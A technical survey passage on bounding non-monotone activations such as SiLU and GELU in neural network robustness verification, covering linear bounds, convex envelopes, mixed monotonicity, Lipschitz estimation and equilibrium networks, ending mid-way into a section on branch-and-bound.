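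Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, give explicit lines for GELU on an interval with l < 0 < u. Their upper line is this chord. Their lower line is a tangent at a point t that the verifier can move between two limits, t₁ and t₂. These are the points where the tangent passes through the left and right ends of the curve:

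f(t₁) + f′(t₁)(l − t₁) = f(l)  and  f(t₂) + f′(t₂)(u − t₂) = f(u).

A binary search finds both. The tangent at any t from t₁ to t₂ is a valid lower line.

This works because a tangent in the convex middle part lies below all of that part. On an outer, concave part, a line lies below the curve if it does at both ends of that part. The inner end also belongs to the convex part, so only the outer end, l or u, needs checking. Moving t to the right lowers the tangent at l and raises it at u, so the valid values of t form one unbroken range. If an endpoint of the interval is in the convex part, that endpoint is the limit for t on that side.

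On [−2, 2], the chord is 0.5z + 0.9545 and the limits are about −1.18 and 1.18. Valid tangents have slopes from −0.116 to 1.116. The limits are symmetric because GELU is z/2 plus an even function (one with equal values at z and −z), and adding z/2 doesn't affect which tangent points are valid.

If the interval lies on one side of 0, it contains at most one inflection point. Shi and colleagues then use the method for S-shaped functions such as sigmoid, reflected where necessary.

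They treat sine similarly. They first check whether the chord is a valid bound on one side, and use a movable tangent where it isn't. On an interval with several troughs, the lower line can touch the curve near the first trough or the last. On [0, 4π], it can range from −0.217z, which passes through the left end of the curve and touches it just before the first trough, through the horizontal line at −1, to z − 4π, the tangent at the right end.

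### The test neuron

The test neuron's interval, [−3, 0], contains only SiLU's left inflection point. The chord from (−3, −0.1423) to (0, 0) has a slope of about 0.04743 and is a valid upper line by the argument about the gate. Since z is never positive on this interval, rounding the slope down raises the line, so 0.0474z is still a valid upper line. Rounding up to 0.0475 would put the line below the curve at z = −3.

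The simplest lower line is the horizontal tangent at the minimum, −0.2785. Together the two lines say

−0.2785 ≤ f(z) ≤ 0.0474z.

For the neuron alone, these lines give the same range as before, [−0.2785, 0]. They help when the network also uses the neuron's input elsewhere. The input x lies in [0, 1] and z = 3x − 3, so the upper line is 0.1422x − 0.1422. If the network's output is f(z) − 0.1x, its linear upper bound is 0.0422x − 0.1422, which is at most −0.1, the output's true maximum. Adding the exact intervals for the two terms gives a looser upper bound of 0.

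Other lower lines are valid too. The tangent works at any point from about −2.148 to 0, with slopes from −0.097 to 0.5. The best choice depends on the rest of the network:

| Output to bound from below | Horizontal tangent | Tangent at −1.5 | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) | −0.2785 | −0.3356 | −0.2785 |
| f(z) + 0.04z | −0.3985 | −0.3356 | −0.3336 |

The tangent at −1.5 has slope −0.041, which loosens the bound on f(z) alone but almost cancels the extra 0.04z in the second output.

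No rule based only on the neuron can make the best choice in both rows. Shi and colleagues therefore let the verifier adjust each tangent point to improve the final bound. In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) automatically tuned CROWN's search for tangent points for sigmoid and tanh. This improved the final lower bound by 25% on average, but their rules don't cover GELU or SiLU.

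### Building lines automatically

Deriving bounding lines by hand for each new function takes expertise. One alternative is to break the function into simple operations and combine their bounds. AutoLiRPA, a library that extends CROWN's bound propagation to general computations, can do this for SiLU by bounding the sigmoid and then multiplying by z. The resulting bounds are sound but can be very loose.

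*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) illustrates this on [−1.5, 5.5]. AutoLiRPA's lower line for SiLU is −0.15z − 0.495, which is −1.32 at z = 5.5, where SiLU is 5.48. The line slopes down although SiLU rises on most of the interval. The multiplication step uses only linear bounds on the sigmoid, so it loses much of the information that both factors come from the same z. The upper line, 0.825z + 0.96, is close to the chord. The area between the two lines is about four times the smallest possible for any valid pair.

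LinSyn works with the function as a whole. To find an upper line, it takes these steps:

1. It evaluates the function at evenly spaced points in the interval.
2. A linear program finds the line with the least area beneath it that is on or above all these points.
3. The line may still dip below the curve between the points, so a numerical optimiser estimates how far it would have to rise.
4. LinSyn raises the line by this amount plus a small allowance of about 10⁻⁶.
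5. dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, tries to prove that the line is above the curve everywhere. It divides the interval into smaller pieces and bounds the function on each. If the proof fails, LinSyn raises the line by another 10⁻⁶ and tries again.

Sampling gives a candidate upper line, but only dReal's proof guarantees that the bound is sound. Lower lines are found in the same way. The method doesn't depend on whether the function is monotone or where it curves, and computing a pair of lines typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

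Paulsen and Wang put LinSyn into AutoLiRPA and compared it with the default decomposition. They used convolutional networks with 2,608 neurons for MNIST and 5,376 for CIFAR-10, and perturbations of 8/255 and 1/255. For each network, they took 100 random test images and tried to certify the ones it classified correctly.

| Network | Certified by decomposition | Certified with LinSyn | Time, decomposition | Time, LinSyn |
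|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SiLU | 34% | 76% | 15 s | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 s | 814 s |
| MNIST, log-log | 0% | 24% | 38 s | 867 s |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 3% | 35% | 69 s | 1,077 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 s | 1,163 s |
| CIFAR-10, log-log | 59% | 69% | 98 s | 717 s |

GELU here means its tanh approximation, which takes many steps to decompose because it contains a cube inside a tanh. That may explain why decomposition did so badly on it and took so long. The log-log function, a monotone S-shaped curve similar to sigmoid, also gained from LinSyn, so non-monotonicity can't be the main cause of the looseness. On a recurrent network whose activations multiply two separate variables, decomposition certified 93% and LinSyn 91%. The two factors don't share an input, so decomposing their product loses little information.

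### The tightest possible lines

LinSyn is designed to minimize the area but doesn't guarantee the minimum. Biktairov and Deshmukh give an exact test for whether a line is optimal in this sense in *SOL*. The area under a line over an interval is the interval's length times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best valid upper line is the one that is lowest at the midpoint.

The curve's upper hull, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below the curve, determines how low an upper line can be at the midpoint. Every valid upper line is on or above this hull, and some valid line touches it at the midpoint. An upper line is therefore optimal exactly when it meets the hull at the midpoint. Similarly, a lower line is optimal exactly when it meets the highest convex function that is nowhere above the curve at the midpoint.

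For the test neuron, the upper hull is the chord, so the chord is the optimal upper line. The tangent at the midpoint, −1.5, is a valid lower line, so it is optimal too. These two lines enclose an area of 0.607, compared with 0.622 when the horizontal tangent is the lower line. The optimal lower line slopes down, so a verifier restricted to non-negative slopes couldn't use it, although here the difference in area is only about 2%.

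If f is neither convex nor concave on the interval, SOL samples f and uses a limit on its slope to bound how much it can change between samples. Suppose the slopes of f and the line are at most L in absolute value. Within a distance δ of a sample point, the gap between f and the line can then shrink by at most 2Lδ. If the gap at the sample point is at least 2Lδ, the line is valid in the whole neighbourhood. Otherwise, SOL can shift the line to make it valid.

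With evenly spaced samples, this rule would need about 450 points to get within 0.01 of the optimal area for SiLU on [−3, 0], where the slope is at most 0.5 in absolute value. To use fewer points, SOL starts with a coarse grid and divides only the cells that would need too large a shift, which are mostly near the points where the line touches the curve. There it also uses a limit on how fast the slope of f changes, which allows larger cells.

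The result is a sound line whose area is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. In a robustness verifier, SOL certified at least as many inputs as the other methods, in as little as a quarter of the time. However, its guarantee applies only to each neuron separately. In the first row of the table for the test neuron, for example, the area-optimal tangent gave the worse bound on the output.

### Convex and concave envelopes

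The hulls in SOL's test can follow the curve where it bends, which a straight line can't. The upper hull is the concave envelope of f, and the lower hull is the convex envelope. They are the tightest bounds available to a solver that accepts any convex constraint.

Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, derive both envelopes for SiLU and GELU. When the interval contains both inflection points, the convex envelope has three parts:

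- a straight line from the left end of the curve to a point t₁, where it is tangent to the curve;
- the curve itself from t₁ to t₂;
- a straight line from t₂, where it is again tangent, to the right end.

The points t₁ and t₂ satisfy the same equations as the limits that Shi and colleagues use for their tangents. The minimum of f lies between t₁ and t₂. The concave envelope is the chord.

Wilhelm and colleagues' result about the chord is correct for SiLU and GELU, because an interval that contains both inflection points also contains 0 and the argument about the gate applies. Their justification, that f falls to its minimum and then rises, isn't enough in general. The function √|x| also falls and then rises, but on [−1, 9] its chord is 2.4 at x = 6, below the function's value of 2.449.

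If the interval contains only one inflection point, Wilhelm and colleagues use the rules for S-shaped functions, with a change of sign if the concave part comes first. This applies to the test neuron, whose convex envelope is a straight line from z = −3 to about −2.148, followed by the curve itself. For the concave envelope, the rule needs a point on the concave part whose tangent passes through the right end of the interval, which is the origin. No such point exists, because SiLU's tangent passes through the origin only at z = 0. An implementation has to check for this case and use the whole chord.

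The table gives the areas that different pairs of bounds enclose for the test neuron.

| Lower bound | Upper bound | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, −0.2785 | Constant, 0 | 0.835 |
| Constant, −0.2785 | Chord | 0.622 |
| Tangent at −1.5 | Chord | 0.607 |
| Convex envelope | Chord | 0.415 |

The convex envelope removes about a third of the area left by the best pair of lines, but CROWN's backward substitution can't use it directly because the method requires linear bounds. Zhang and colleagues also considered parabolas as bounds, but these can make the final step non-convex unless the verifier chooses their curvature carefully.

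Wilhelm and colleagues wanted the envelopes for global optimisation, in which a solver looks for the input that minimises a network's output and proves that no other input gives a lower one. This is closely related to verification, since a margin is positive everywhere exactly when its minimum is positive. They compared the envelopes with McCormick relaxations, which bound each operation in a formula separately and combine the results, much as AutoLiRPA does. Their solver, EAGO, minimised the sum of the outputs of 100 random networks for each activation, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem.

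| Activation | Solved, McCormick | Solved, envelopes | Average time, McCormick | Average time, envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 94 | 96 | 4.2 s | 1.1 s |
| Softplus | 88 | 93 | 7.2 s | 2.4 s |
| SiLU | 78 | 91 | 36.8 s | 5.0 s |
| GELU | 59 | 76 | 82.7 s | 19.6 s |

The averages are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very slow problems. SiLU and GELU took longer than the monotone functions with either method, and using the envelopes increased the number of solved problems most for these two. The commercial solver BARON solved 87 of the SiLU problems, in 9.6 seconds on average, and didn't support GELU.

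Computing the envelopes takes longer per neuron because the solver has to find the tangent points. For SiLU on [−3, 3] it took 1.41 microseconds instead of 0.19, and for GELU 249 instead of 135. The tighter bounds saved more time than this added, because they reduced the number of cases to examine.

The networks had at most four hidden layers of five neurons, and their weights were random, so the times are weak evidence about large trained networks. With the envelopes, EAGO also gave unsound answers, reporting that four of the sigmoid problems and seven of the softplus problems had no solution. These problems must have solutions, because the only constraints were limits on each input. Wilhelm and colleagues attribute the errors to rounding in the relaxations. EAGO made no such errors on SiLU or GELU.

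## Slope bounds: mixed monotonicity, Lipschitz constants and equilibrium networks

Linear bounds need a pair of lines for each activation function and each interval. Some other methods need only the smallest and largest slope of the activation. Slopes are easier to bound than curves, and negative slopes aren't an obstacle in principle, but several of these methods assume that the smallest slope is at least 0, which is equivalent to assuming that the activation is monotonically non-decreasing.

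### Two corners and an error term

Meyer's verification method, mixed monotonicity, starts from the fact that an output's extreme values lie at two opposite corners of the input box if the output always rises with some inputs and always falls with the others. Proposition 2 in Meyer's paper extends this to outputs whose slopes can change sign.

Take one output f of a function with inputs xⱼ in [lⱼ, uⱼ], and suppose the slope of f in the direction of xⱼ always lies in [dⱼ, Dⱼ]. The method chooses a low corner p, a high corner q and a correction eⱼ for each input:

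- if dⱼ + Dⱼ ≥ 0, then pⱼ = lⱼ, qⱼ = uⱼ and eⱼ = max(0, −dⱼ);
- otherwise, pⱼ = uⱼ, qⱼ = lⱼ and eⱼ = max(0, Dⱼ).

For every x in the box,

f(p) − E ≤ f(x) ≤ f(q) + E,  where E = Σ eⱼ(uⱼ − lⱼ).

The proof adds linear terms to f. If the slope for xⱼ is mostly positive but can fall as low as −0.1, then f + 0.1xⱼ never decreases as xⱼ grows. If the slope is mostly negative, subtracting a suitable multiple of xⱼ gives a function that never increases as xⱼ grows. The modified function has its minimum at p and its maximum at q. Removing the linear terms loosens the lower and upper bounds by at most E each.

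For the test neuron, with its pre-activation in [−3, 0], SiLU's slope lies between −0.0998 and 0.5. The low corner is −3, the high corner is 0, and E = 0.0998 × 3 ≈ 0.30. The bounds are therefore

[−0.142 − 0.300, 0 + 0.300] = [−0.442, 0.300],

which is 2.7 times as wide as the true range of [−0.2785, 0]. On [−5, −2] SiLU's slope is negative throughout, so E = 0 and the corners swap. The result, [f(−2), f(−5)], is exact. The error term appears only if the interval contains SiLU's minimum.

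### Why the method can gain across layers

Proposition 2 is never tighter than the exact range of a single neuron, but it also applies to several layers at once. Slopes from different neurons can then cancel before the error term is computed.

Suppose a second neuron outputs the test neuron's input x unchanged, where x lies in [0, 1], and the network's output is f(3x − 3) + 0.4x. The first term has a slope between −0.30 and 1.5, so the sum has a slope between 0.10 and 1.9. The output therefore increases with x, and its values at x = 0 and x = 1 give its exact range, [−0.142, 0.4]. IBP with exact ranges for both neurons gives [−0.2785, 0.4], because it adds the minimums of the two terms even though they occur at different values of x.

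The gain is larger on the background section's example network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), with x₁ in [2, 4] and x₂ in [1, 3]. Only the first ReLU is uncertain, and its slope s lies in [0, 1]. The output has slope s in x₁ and 1 − s in x₂. Neither slope can be negative, so the output is smallest at (2, 1) and largest at (4, 3), which gives the exact range, [2, 4]. IBP gave [1, 6] and backward substitution gave [2, 4.5].

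Bounding the slopes of a longer stretch of a network means multiplying interval matrices, one for each layer, and these products soon become loose. Treating each layer separately keeps the slope bounds tight but loses the links between neurons. Meyer notes that the best compromise depends on the network and the input box, so there's no way to choose it in advance.

### An algorithm that tries every partial network

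Meyer's algorithm avoids the choice by applying Proposition 2 to every run of consecutive layers. A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 of these partial networks. With three layers there are six: each layer alone, layers 1–2, layers 2–3, and the whole network. For each layer l in turn, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It uses interval arithmetic to bound the layer's pre-activations.
2. It computes the exact range of the activation's slope on each of these intervals, by applying the rule for functions with up to three monotone pieces to the derivative.
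3. For every starting layer k, it bounds the slopes of layers k to l by multiplying these slope ranges, the weight matrix and the slope bounds it already has for layers k to l − 1.
4. It applies Proposition 2 to layers k to l as a single function.
5. It intersects the l resulting intervals for each neuron and passes the intersection on to the next layer.

All the intervals contain the true values, so their intersection does too. The final bounds are the tightest that Proposition 2 can give for any way of cutting the network into consecutive pieces, but the number of partial networks needed grows with L².

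Every partial network ends with post-activations, because these are the inputs of the next layer. This gives Meyer another reason to define every layer, including the last, with its own activation.

To add an activation function, a user supplies the function, its derivative, and the points where the derivative reaches its global minimum and maximum. By comparison, Meyer counts several hundred lines of code in VeriNet for finding good linear bounds for S-shaped functions.

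For monotone activations, the algorithm is never looser than IBP. With these activations, Proposition 2 has no error term on a single layer, and its two corners give the smallest and largest pre-activations, so it reproduces the endpoint rule. This argument fails for a SiLU neuron whose input interval contains SiLU's minimum point, as the test neuron shows.

### Meyer's experiments

Meyer compared the algorithm with five fast bounding methods that don't rely on an optimiser: IBP, CROWN, VeriNet, ReluVal and Neurify, a successor to ReluVal. Meyer reimplemented them in Matlab from their original papers and left out the steps that some of the tools use to refine their answers, so the results compare the bounding rules rather than the full tools.

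The first benchmark used three ReLU networks for MNIST digits, with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons. On 250 images with perturbations of 0.03, the new bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than IBP's. They were at least as tight as CROWN's on 70.4% of the images for the shallowest network, but on only 15.6% for the deepest. On the deepest network, the new method took an average of 69 seconds per image, compared with 10 for CROWN and 0.025 for IBP.

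On a benchmark network with sigmoid activations, CROWN and VeriNet failed on all 250 images. Meyer attributes this to very loose bounds, which led to pre-activations so negative that Matlab evaluated e⁻ˣ as infinite and couldn't compute the sigmoid's slope. Writing the slope as σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) would give 0 instead of an error. Both methods also failed with perturbations 1,000 times smaller, so a numerical problem in the reimplementation is at least as plausible an explanation. The 100% success rates against these two methods on this network are therefore weak evidence.

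For the main comparison, Meyer generated 10,000 small networks with one to five layers and at most 30 neurons in each hidden layer. Another 1,000 larger networks had five to ten layers, 500 to 1,000 inputs and 100 to 200 neurons in each hidden layer. Each input could vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. Meyer measured tightness by the Euclidean norm of the vector of output-interval widths.

| Result for mixed monotonicity | ReLU | Tanh | ELU | SiLU |
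|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks: strictly tighter than IBP | 73% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| Small networks: at least as tight as CROWN | 43% | 31% | 38% | no comparison |
| Large networks: strictly tighter than IBP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Large networks: at least as tight as CROWN | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | no comparison |
| Large networks: time per neuron | 33 ms | 29 ms | 34 ms | 33 ms |
| The same for IBP | 0.016 ms | 0.018 ms | 0.016 ms | 0.018 ms |

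On the large SiLU networks, the method took about 1,800 times as long as IBP and produced the same bounds. This is probably because the slope bounds for several wide layers were too loose to help, so only the single-layer calculations affected the result. The 100% entries against CROWN also need careful interpretation, because saturation made almost all the bounds equal on tanh, and the reimplemented CROWN returned no numerical result for any ELU network. On large ReLU networks, where CROWN worked normally, its bounds were almost always tighter than the method's.

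The experiments show that mixed monotonicity can improve on interval bounds for small SiLU networks, but not how it compares with good linear bounds, because CROWN and VeriNet did not come with linear bounds for SiLU.

Meyer reports bounds at least as tight as IBP's on every SiLU network, even though IBP used exact ranges in this comparison. The published algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because Proposition 2 is looser than the exact range on a wide interval. For a SiLU neuron with a pre-activation in [−20, 20], it gives about [−4.0, 24.0], while the exact range is [−0.28, 20]. The reported ties would make sense if the code also intersected each layer's bounds with the exact ranges, but the published algorithm has no such step. Adding one would be sound, take almost no time and guarantee the reported result.

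Meyer's method requires only that a function have bounded slopes, which makes it easy to extend. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) applies it to networks whose weights and biases are known only to lie within intervals.

### Networks built from two monotone parts

For the test neuron, Proposition 2 in effect bounds SiLU(z) + 0.0998z and 0.0998z separately, which gives a width of 0.741. Bounding the two parts of the Jordan decomposition separately gives a width of 0.415.

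No other pair of monotone functions can give a width below 0.415. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) prove in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* that the width is at least the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls over the interval. They extend the result to several inputs by taking the largest total change along any path on which no input decreases.

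Their example is f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Writing it as x − 2max(x − 1, 0) gives the bounds [−2, 2], while min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. No other split into an increasing and a decreasing part gives tighter bounds than the second, because f rises by 1 and falls by 1. The true range, [0, 1], is half as wide.

Fingerhut and colleagues build this structure into the network instead of looking for it afterwards. Their network is the difference of two subnetworks, Φ₊ − Φ₋, which both have non-negative weights and monotone activations. For inputs between the corners l and u, the output lies between Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) and Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l). The network can be non-monotone even though all its activations are monotone.

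The training loss includes the width of these bounds. On a test function with one input, a small penalty on width reduced the ratio of the computed width to the sampled true width from 1.82 to 1.004, while R², the share of variance explained, went from 0.985 to 0.988. A larger penalty reduced accuracy because it flattened the learned function.

In another comparison, on eight-layer networks of this type, the two-corner calculation had an average ratio of 1.05 and took 0.21 milliseconds. CROWN averaged 1.26 and took 54 milliseconds, while α-CROWN, which also optimises its lines, averaged 1.002 and took 4,330 milliseconds. With four layers, CROWN gave tighter bounds than the two-corner calculation. IBP gives exactly the same bounds as the two-corner calculation on networks of this type, but took about 11 times as long on the eight-layer ones.

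Fingerhut and colleagues tested the design only on regression and small dynamical systems, so it's unclear whether it would suit large classifiers. It also can't help with a SiLU network that is already trained.

### Slope restriction and the Lipschitz constant

Slope bounds also limit how strongly a network can magnify a change in its input. The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which moving the input by any distance ε moves the output by at most Kε. The margin between two logits then changes by at most √2·Kε, so the network is robust to the change if the original margin is larger than this.

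The simplest upper bound on K multiplies together the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix and the largest absolute slope of each activation, so it doesn't matter whether the activation ever decreases. SiLU adds a factor of 1.10 per layer, its largest slope, and its small negative slopes have no effect. This bound is often very loose. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite earlier experiments in which it was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

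Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, get tighter bounds with a method called LipSDP. It uses both the smallest slope α and the largest slope β of the activation. If a neuron's pre-activation changes by Δv and its post-activation by Δh, the ratio Δh/Δv lies between α and β, and therefore

(Δh − αΔv)(Δh − βΔv) ≤ 0.

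Let Δx and Δy be the changes in the network's input and output. LipSDP looks for weights tᵢ ≥ 0, one for each neuron, and the smallest ρ such that

‖Δy‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² ≤ Σ tᵢ(Δhᵢ − αΔvᵢ)(Δhᵢ − βΔvᵢ)

for all changes that are consistent with the weight matrices. Every term on the right is at most zero in a real network, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ √ρ‖Δx‖, and √ρ is an upper bound on K. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign.

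For ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, α = 0 and β = 1 are valid slope bounds. The constraint for one neuron becomes Δh² ≤ ΔvΔh, so the output moves in the same direction as the input and no further. Without the direction, only |Δh| ≤ |Δv| remains.

Fazlyab and colleagues require α ≥ 0 in their definition and write that "all activation functions used in deep learning" satisfy it. That wasn't true in 2019, since GELU and Swish already existed. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) makes the same assumption. Both papers describe activations as gradients of convex functions, which rules out any function that decreases somewhere. However, the quadratic constraint is valid for any α below β, so LipSDP works for SiLU if the user enters the correct slope bounds.

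### What a negative lower slope costs

SiLU's slopes lie between −0.0998 and 1.0998. For GELU, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the largest slope is 1.1289, at √2, and the smallest is −0.1289. A verifier can safely use [−0.129, 1.129], but the interval [−0.128, 1.128] quoted in the background is slightly too narrow.

Kuang and colleagues illustrate the value of monotonicity with the difference of two neurons, φ(μx) − φ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. From the slope bounds alone, the difference can have a slope of up to βμ − αλ. Take μ = 2 and λ = 1, and add biases to get

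y = φ(2x + b₁) − φ(x + b₂).

| Information used | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Slopes in [0, 1] | 2 |
| SiLU's slopes, about [−0.1, 1.1] | 2.30 |
| GELU's slopes, about [−0.129, 1.129] | 2.39 |
| SiLU's largest absolute slope only | 3.30 |
| Product of layer norms, for SiLU | 3.48 |

LipSDP returns 2 and 2.30 for the first two rows. SiLU's larger maximum slope accounts for two-thirds of the increase and its negative slope for the rest. The increase is modest, and LipSDP keeps most of its advantage over the product bound.

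Using [0, 1] for a SiLU network would avoid this loss but would be unsound. With b₁ = 2.4 and b₂ = −2.4, the first neuron has its largest slope at x = 0 and the second has its most negative slope there. The network's slope at that point is about 2.30, so a bound of 2 is false. With both biases at zero, these extremes occur at different inputs, and the true Lipschitz constant is about 1.26. LipSDP gives both networks the same bound because its constraints contain no biases.

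For sine, with slopes in [−1, 1], the constraint contains no information about direction. Kuang and colleagues note that sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always zero, but a method based on slopes alone still has to allow for a slope of 2. They conclude that using monotone activations is partly a habit inherited from neuroscience and control theory. Their networks use sine and cosine in pairs and rely on the simple product bound during training. This approach achieved a lower classification loss than methods based on semidefinite programs at most of the Lipschitz limits they tested.

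They also show that rescaling can recover much of LipSDP's advantage. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change a ReLU network's output, but it can change the product bound. On a three-layer MNIST network, the best rescaling they found reduced this bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A faster method related to LipSDP gave a bound of 17.88 but took almost five minutes. The rescaled bound is also valid for SiLU, because it uses only the activation's largest absolute slope, but rescaling the weights of a SiLU network would generally change its output.

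### Where newer Lipschitz methods still assume α = 0

The faster related method in that experiment was *ECLipsE* (2024), which replaces LipSDP's single large matrix condition with a small one for each layer. This replacement relies on αβ = 0. *Data-driven discrete-time deep recurrent neural network-based modeling for dissipative systems* (2026) also sets the αβ term to zero, which is correct for the ReLU, tanh and exponential linear functions it names, but not for SiLU.

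*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) removes this restriction and gives every neuron its own slope bounds. Working forwards through the network, the method bounds how far each pre-activation can move for inputs within a given distance of a centre, finds the activation's slopes on the resulting interval, and uses them in the next layer's matrix condition. Narrower slope ranges never make the final bound worse.

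For small input regions, this could help SiLU considerably. A neuron with a pre-activation in [1, 2] has slopes between about 0.93 and 1.09, instead of between −0.10 and 1.10, so it is almost linear on that interval.

The fastest variant, which solves each layer's problem with a formula, still requires that α and β not have opposite signs, as does the theorem that guarantees a solution at every layer. Xu and Sivaranjani call this condition "very mild" and list ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, ELU and leaky ReLU as examples. SiLU violates it whenever the function's minimum lies in the interior of a neuron's interval. In that case, the layer problems can still be solved, because sufficiently small weights tᵢ keep the matrices positive, but the formula no longer applies.

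Slope bounds also need care for monotone activations, because their slopes usually rise and fall. Xu and Sivaranjani define the bounds correctly, but their printed formula for tanh checks the slope only at the interval's endpoints, which is the same error as using only endpoint values in interval arithmetic for a non-monotone activation. On [−1, 2], the formula gives a maximum slope of 0.42, but the slope at 0 is 1.

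The original LipSDP also contains an error unrelated to negative slopes. Its constraints on pairs of neurons assume that the difference between their outputs changes like the output of a single neuron. Suppose one ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) explains that the same activation function can respond differently to equal input changes that start from different points. Using one weight per neuron, as in the formula above and in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), avoids the problem.

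Some activations don't fit the slope constraint because they combine several neurons, for instance by sorting their values. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives other constraints for these activations, but SiLU and GELU don't require them.

### Why equilibrium networks need slopes between 0 and 1

In a Lipschitz bound, a negative slope loosens the result. In an equilibrium network, it can leave the output undefined. Such a network doesn't compute its hidden values layer by layer. It looks for values z that satisfy

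z = φ(Wz + Ux + b),

where x is the input. This equation may have no solution or several, so the designer needs a guarantee that there is exactly one.

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, give a condition on W. For some m > 0 and every vector a, they require

a · (I − W)a ≥ m‖a‖².

Writing W as (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ, with A and B free, ensures that I − W is a "strongly monotone operator" throughout training. Strong monotonicity here is a property of the weights, not of the activation.

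Winston and Kolter also require the activation φ to be the proximal operator of a convex function f, which means that φ(v) is the number u that minimises ½(u − v)² + f(u). Revay and colleagues prove that a scalar function has this form exactly when its slopes lie in [0, 1].

The proof of uniqueness shows where the slopes matter. Suppose z and z′ both solve the equation for the same x. Let Δz be their difference, so that the pre-activations differ by Δv = WΔz. Slopes in [0, 1] give Δzᵢ² ≤ ΔzᵢΔvᵢ for each neuron. Adding these inequalities gives

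‖Δz‖² ≤ Δz · WΔz ≤ (1 − m)‖Δz‖²,

which is possible only if Δz = 0.

With one neuron, the condition on W is W < 1, so W = −20 is allowed. For a monotone φ, the equation z = φ(−20z + c) has at most one solution, because the left side rises with z and the right side never does. With SiLU and c = −6, it has three solutions, at about −0.021, −0.159 and −0.257. SiLU has a negative slope to the left of its minimum, and multiplying that slope by the negative weight makes the right side rise with z when the pre-activation is in that region. The solver and its starting point would determine which solution the network returns, and a proof about one solution wouldn't cover the others.

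| Slopes of φ | Weights W that guarantee one solution for one neuron |
|---|---|
| In [0, 1] | W < 1 |
| SiLU's, about [−0.1, 1.1] | −10.0 < W < 0.909 |
| At most 1.1 in absolute value | −0.909 < W < 0.909 |

The last row is the standard fallback for any activation with bounded slopes. *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (2025) uses it for a single implicit neuron, requiring the recurrent weight to be below 1/L in absolute value, where L is the activation's largest absolute slope. This bound works because each pass through the equation then brings any two candidate solutions closer together, but it also rules out most of the negative weights that SiLU could safely use.

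The middle row comes from LipSDP's quadratic constraint. For several neurons, the same argument shows that there is at most one solution if

a · (I − αW)ᵀ(I − βW)a > 0

for every non-zero vector a. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives back Winston and Kolter's condition on W. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026), which studies when a network's state settles down regardless of where it starts, also treats slopes in [0, 1] separately from slopes in [−1, 1].

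Other guarantees for equilibrium networks depend on the same assumption about the activation. Revay and colleagues relax the condition on W by allowing a different positive weight for each neuron, but they still require slopes in [0, 1]. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) measures distances by the largest entry of a vector and assumes weakly increasing activations with slopes of at most 1. The one-neuron example with W = −20 meets both papers' conditions on the weights, so neither result would hold for SiLU.

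A positive m also allows for some rounding of the weights, which *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies. If rounding changes W by a matrix whose largest stretching factor is below m, the condition still holds with a smaller m. The work of Revay and colleagues shows that m > 0 is not necessary for a unique solution, although the 2026 paper calls it both necessary and sufficient. For example, if the first neuron depends on the second with weight 4 and there are no other connections, Winston and Kolter's condition fails, but the solution is still unique because the second neuron's value can be computed first and then used to compute the first's.

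Even when an equilibrium network's equation has a unique solution, a verifier has to bound that solution over a set of inputs. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (2021) does this using mixed monotonicity, which separates the increasing and decreasing parts of the equation.

A designer who wants a smooth activation in an equilibrium network could use (SiLU(v) + 0.1v)/1.2. Its slopes lie between 0 and 1, so Winston and Kolter's guarantee applies, but it no longer has SiLU's dip.

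## Splitting into cases and reaching exact answers

When a bound is too loose to show whether a property holds, branch-and-bound tries to find out by splitting the problem into cases, which narrows the neurons' intervals and tightens the bounds in each case. It works for both monotone and non-monotone activations. The number of cases it needs depends mainly on how strongly the activation curves.

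### One split per ReLU neuron

The background's example network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. With x₁ in [2, 4] and x₂ in [1, 3], its output never exceeds 4, but backward substitution gave an upper bound of 4.5. That bound can't prove that the output stays below 4.2. Splitting the uncertain neuron at x₁ − x₂ = 0 does prove it:

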